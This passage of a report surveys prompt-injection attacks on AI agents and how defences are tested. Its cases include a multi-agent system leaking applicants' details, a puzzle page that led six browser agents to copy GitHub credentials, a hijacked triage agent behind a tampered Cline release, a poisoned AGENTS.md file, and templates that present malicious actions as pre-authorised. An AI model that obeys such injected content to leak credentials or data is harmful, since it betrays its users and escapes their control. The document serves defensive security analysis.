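Labels can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read job applications from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. CaMeL protected each agent, but without additional data policies. The coordinator put the untrusted summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. A payload in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. The system as a whole departed from its plan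 even though each agent followed its own. The researchers' fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

A payload can make the quarantined model give a false answer, such as a summary that omits an urgent email or a report that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent takes no forbidden action, but a user who believes the false bank details may pay the attacker. CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its guarantee.

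An agent can reveal private information through a side channel, without putting it in a message. If the agent opens a public web page only when a private email mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. FIDES controls the direct flow of data into tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from their order or timing. Preventing every such inference would require blocking almost any public action after the agent had read something private. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in its own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger.

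**Mistaken approvals.** An attacker can't stop FIDES from asking for approval, but may influence what the user sees and believes when answering. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work and assume in their measurements that the user answers correctly. Fewer prompts should reduce the loss of attention that Anthropic found among its users, but won't help a user the attacker has already convinced.

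### Testing a design that has a proof

A proof of security assumes that every tool call goes through the check, the labels are right, the policy forbids what the user would object to, and people approve only what they should. Testing such a design means looking for an assumption that is false in the actual product. If the check ignores wording, rewording a payload thousands of times is a poor way to find one. Testers learn more by giving the payload a false label, routing it through another agent, or tricking a user into endorsing it.

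A system can have a low average attack success rate even when its security guarantee is broken. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the repaired version. The researchers had already shown that applying CaMeL to each agent separately didn't guarantee security for the system as a whole.

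The FIDES evaluation has a similar limitation. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave a clean test of the policy checks, but it didn't test whether a developer who didn't know the attacks would have labelled the right fields. The researchers also removed some apparent attack successes by hand, including Slack messages that the policy allowed. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack did anything the policy prohibited. An attack could still have done something unwanted that the policy allowed.

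Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for harder tests in June 2026. They noted that the designers of these systems had mostly tested them with fixed attacks, which had also made the twelve defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Under the protocol, the attacker knows the policy and can optimise payloads against it, falsify the apparent source of data, try to win the user's endorsement, and probe for side channels. The tester reports successful harmful actions, task completion relative to an undefended agent, requests for endorsement, and the extra computing required.

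Their first run of the protocol covered only part of this. They tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal in the same environment, and repeated the test three times. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step, so that the policy writer would allow it.

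| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, but it cut the mean share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

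The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. The template was adapted to the defence, but nobody revised it when it failed. Its milder wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. The Slack environment has eight tasks and five goals, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of two or three attacks per run. The office environment adds nothing to the comparison, because the model resisted every attack there even without Progent.

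*AutoDojo* tested four designs of this kind, including CaMeL and Progent, against an attacker that revised its payloads. The revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, no better than the fixed attack, while the success rate against the filter PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%. This supports the view that rules on actions are harder to defeat by rewording than filters on text. But the attacker had only six rounds of revision, saw only whether its attacks worked, and didn't try to win approvals or exploit side channels.

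### Combining design and training

The main advantage of a design guarantee is that it doesn't weaken against better attackers. The stronger version of Shade hijacked Claude Opus 5 far more often than the earlier one, but a correct rule about recipients would hold against both. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

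Model robustness is more useful than a design rule where nobody can write the rule in advance. A well-trained model may detect a suspicious invoice or refuse to repeat a false claim, and it can follow a to-do list without treating every item as a possible attack. The newest models also complete most AgentDojo tasks while resisting the standard attacks, so a strict design may stop them from completing more legitimate tasks than the number of successful standard attacks it prevents. It would help mainly against attackers better than those in the benchmark.

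The two approaches work well together. Adding Progent to Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, and adding it to a version of Meta's Llama trained against injection lowered the rate from 4.8% to 0.3%. The case for fixed rules is strongest for actions that are serious and easy to specify, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Training can reduce the number of attacks that reach those rules and provide some protection where there are no rules.

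GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor runs read-only tools on its own but asks the user before running others. This rule depends on the tool rather than the source of the data, so Copilot asks the user to approve harmless actions as well as hijacked ones. According to Kolluri and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also rely on human confirmation for consequential actions. Anthropic's auto mode adds probes and an action classifier, but these can make mistakes, so they don't provide a guarantee.

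## From test results to claims about products in use

Most agents on sale rely partly on safeguards that can make mistakes, so buyers have to judge them from test results rather than proofs. A test result describes how rarely one attacker succeeded against one configuration. A claim that the product is robust is about what will happen to its users. The result supports the claim only under four conditions:

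1. Users have the same version, settings, tools and permissions that the testers had.
2. The scenarios resemble what users do with the product, including the places where an outsider could plant a payload.
3. The test's attacker is at least as strong as the attackers the product will meet.
4. The checker recognises every outcome that users would count as harm.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret. If it worked on the real product and did something harmful, the product has a weakness, however unusual the scenario.

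### A puzzle that defeated six browser agents

The browser-security company LayerX built a web page with a game in which wrong answers win, and asked five AI browsers and one browser extension to play it. Once an agent accepted the reversed rules, the game sent it to the user's work account on GitHub, where programmers store code, and instructed it to copy login credentials. All six agents handed over the credentials. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is hypnotised to obey a certain phrase.

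| Product | Date LayerX reported the attack | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

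LayerX sells protection for AI browsers, so it benefits from alarming results, and the table gives only its side of each exchange. LayerX doesn't say which product versions it attacked, how many attempts it made or how often they worked. If it attacked each product once, six successes out of six would suggest an average success rate above 60%, but if it made hundreds of attempts, the true rate could be very low.

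The demonstration also doesn't indicate how many victims there would be. LayerX ran it in a controlled environment with a plain text file of credentials, and the user had asked the agent to play the game. Nobody knows how many people would ask an agent to solve a stranger's puzzle while logged in to their work accounts.

Many injection tests would have missed this attack, because the attacker wrote the entire page and the user's task was to do what the page asked. Following the page's instructions was legitimate until the step that involved the credentials.

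The attack doesn't contradict any published rate for Atlas or Comet, because neither OpenAI's account of hardening Atlas nor the Trail of Bits audit of Comet gave one. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's later result of zero successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 5. LayerX reported the weakness in the Chrome extension six months before Opus 5 was released, and Anthropic ran its test in a different product, Claude Cowork, so the result isn't evidence that Anthropic has since fixed the extension.

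LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before they read anything in a logged-in account. That would interrupt the attack regardless of the story on the page, although a user absorbed in the game might still approve the request.

### Twenty thousand Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker connected through a server near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

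The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report a total of 20,225 people affected, and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general calls its figure of 37 people in that state an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners. The total is probably an upper bound too.

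Meta says the support tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users verify their identity. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool.

Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection. The attacker was a user who made a plain request, and the product granted it. Nobody hid a payload or tried to override the developer's instructions. A model that resisted every injection could have granted the same request, so a perfect score on an injection benchmark would have been no evidence against this weakness. A penetration tester might have found it quickly by asking for a reset link to somebody else's account.

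Meta's distinction between the tool and the faulty code is useful for deciding what to repair, but users receive both as one product. That product lacked a simple design rule that reset links go only to an address already on the account. Meta and the hackers both said the method failed on accounts with another protection outside the model, two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

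BHRRC, a human rights organisation that tracks companies' conduct, quotes a March blog post in which Meta said its AI support system could prevent account takeovers. The system would detect suspicious combinations of changes, such as a login from a new location followed by a new password. Even if the system did this well, Meta's claim covered only one of the ways the product affected account security.

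### One hijacked agent and 4,000 downloads

The attack on Cline, a popular coding assistant, involved prompt injection. Cline's developers used an agent based on Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. According to Khan's *Clinejection*, anyone with a GitHub account could have hijacked this agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. The agent had broad privileges, so an attacker could use it to tamper with files that Cline's build system reused, and then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

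Someone published a tampered version of Cline, 2.3.0, on 17 February. In Cline's own account, *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) says the intruder used a compromised publishing credential and made one change, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The link to prompt injection comes from an outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which concluded that the attacker had found Khan's demonstration before he published it and used the same method to steal credentials.

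Stopping new injections doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Cline removed the vulnerable sorting agent, but if the investigation is right, the stolen credential still worked at least eight days after the vulnerability ended.

A coding benchmark could include a payload in a problem report and record whether the agent obeyed it. It would count this as one success among thousands of attempts, with no sign that a single success could reach 4,000 machines. The people who downloaded the tampered version didn't need to have used the sorting agent at all. They could have chosen the most robust model available for their own work and still received OpenClaw. (The number of downloads isn't the number of people harmed, since automated systems also download software.)

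### Weaknesses around the model

Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a file disguised as a set of instructions for the agent could make it send out a user's confidential documents. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Cowork restricted which internet addresses the agent could contact, but Anthropic's own service was on the permitted list, and the agent sent the documents out through it. Two months earlier, Shade's attacks had failed in all 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.5. That result couldn't cover the network rule in Cowork, which Anthropic had not yet released.

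TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, another agent, as in the inbox example. Manus recognised an obvious payload and warned the user. When the researchers disguised a harmless command in an unusual form of computer code, Manus decoded the command and ran it before warning the user. The developer has since fixed the flaw. A checker that read only the agent's final message could have scored both cases as successful defences, because both messages contained a warning.

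An attacker may also use files that an agent is supposed to obey. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for instructions in files with this name. This one contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to an account without a password. The firm stopped the attack before it did significant damage, and reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. It thinks the companies have nothing to patch, because following such files is part of the agents' job. A test that treats instruction files as trusted would not include this kind of attack.

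### How common are real attacks?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that visited 100 randomly chosen pages a day would open one of these pages about every three and a half years.

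Site operators had written about 80% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away from their content or to identify automated visitors. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. When injections found through two other search services were included, the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. Models followed the injections in at most 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in about 1% or fewer when they received more of the page's structure.

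Google found a similar mixture of pranks, experiments and attempts to promote websites. Few of the pages tried to steal data, and those that did rarely used the better methods that researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated.

Both scans probably make real attacks look cruder than they are. They began by searching for familiar phrases, so they would miss attackers who avoided those phrases, and neither covered private email. Attackers can also draw agents to their pages by pushing the pages up the search rankings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns, discovered by the security firm Zscaler, that did this. One used false software documentation for a payment scam, and the other impersonated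 a cryptocurrency service.

A malicious page is evidence of an attempted attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The group knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use.

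The sender of an injected prompt may also be a well-known business, which a threat model limited to criminals would leave out. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop.

Attacks can also come through an agent's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers an Ox Security study of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard. Of the servers Ox had flagged as suspicious, 22% contained injections or manipulated tool descriptions. The share among all servers would be much lower if most are harmless. Ox also found that 67% ran on their publishers' own computers, where customers can't check the code. A publisher can therefore change what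 a tool does after a test, even if the agent's developer changes nothing.

So far, the known harm from injection has been small compared with the success rates in adaptive tests, at least partly because attacks have been weak and infrequent. A 65% success rate in an adaptive test does not predict how often breaches will occur, and the shortage of known victims does not prove that products could withstand better attackers.

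### What official bodies ask for

None of the main official or industry guidance sets a maximum attack success rate for agents. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI asked the public how to secure agents and measure their security. Discussing the indirect-injection competition, NIST says evaluations must keep changing because real attackers adapt to their targets. CAISI has also found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, but such comparisons don't establish that any model is safe enough.

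OWASP's guidance for agentic applications lists ten kinds of risk, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and excessive privileges, with ways to reduce each one. A developer can use it to check a design for missing protections, but can follow all the advice without measuring how often attacks succeed.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding, but only for "high-risk" systems. These must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but gives no numbers for these requirements. Article 13 comes closer to requiring measurement, since providers must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested and what could change it.

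The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not a general email assistant. Hiring is a realistic target, since Khodayari and colleagues found injections aimed at recruitment systems.

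Regulators would struggle to set a useful threshold. If the law had allowed no more than 1% of attacks to succeed, Opus 5 would have passed Anthropic's coding test in July and failed it in September, after Shade had improved. The law would have to specify an attacker and a budget, then replace them as stronger attackers appeared.

Requirements about particular actions would stay useful longer. A tester can check whether a support agent ever sends a reset link to an address that isn't on the account, and the answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. For actions that nobody can restrict so precisely, a regulator could require developers to publish a success rate and the test conditions.

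### A claim with its conditions attached

The Decoder reported zero successful browser attacks on Opus 5 and noted that the result depended on auto mode. A complete claim needs more information, which the table lists for this result.

| Element | Opus 5's browser result |
|---|---|
| Product version | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork, as tested for the model's launch |
| Surface | Browser |
| Threat model | An outsider who controls content that the agent is sure to see |
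| Attacker | Professional red-teamers, who supplied the payloads |
| Budget | 10 attempts in each of 129 curated scenarios |
| Success condition | The agent carries out the attacker's goal, according to the test's checker |
| Safeguards | Both parts of auto mode on; without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded |
| Task cost | Not given with the result |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios, for the same attacker and similar scenarios |
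| Date | July 2026 |

A rewritten headline could read, "In July 2026, attacks by professional red-teamers against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on failed in all 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each." The next sentence should give the 2.3% bound and say that Anthropic didn't report how often the safeguards interrupted harmless tasks.

This version is still favourable to Anthropic, and it is more useful to customers. People who use Cowork without auto mode can see that the result of zero doesn't apply to them. A company worried about attackers who practise on test accounts can tell that ten attempts per scenario is few.

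The entry for the success condition should be more specific than the one in the table. "The attacker's goal" could mean sending out a password, changing a summary or opening an unwanted page. A developer could list the goals and give the number of successes for each, without publishing the payloads. The entry should also say whether an attempt still counted as a success if the agent reported it to the user.

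A buyer can fill some of the gaps by running its own test. VentureBeat advises companies to commission an independent red team before they deploy an agent. The team can use the company's own tools, permissions and typical tasks, which a developer's general test can't reproduce. However, it may be less skilled than the developer's attackers, so a low attack success rate in the company's test shouldn't replace a higher rate from a stronger attacker.

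The claim should also include the conditions that would make it invalid. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's report on sabotage risks lists developments that would undermine its conclusions, and suggests that buyers ask every vendor for a similar list. For prompt injection, the list should include a new model, new tools or permissions, a change to the safeguards, and any attacker that breaks more scenarios than the stated bound within the same budget.
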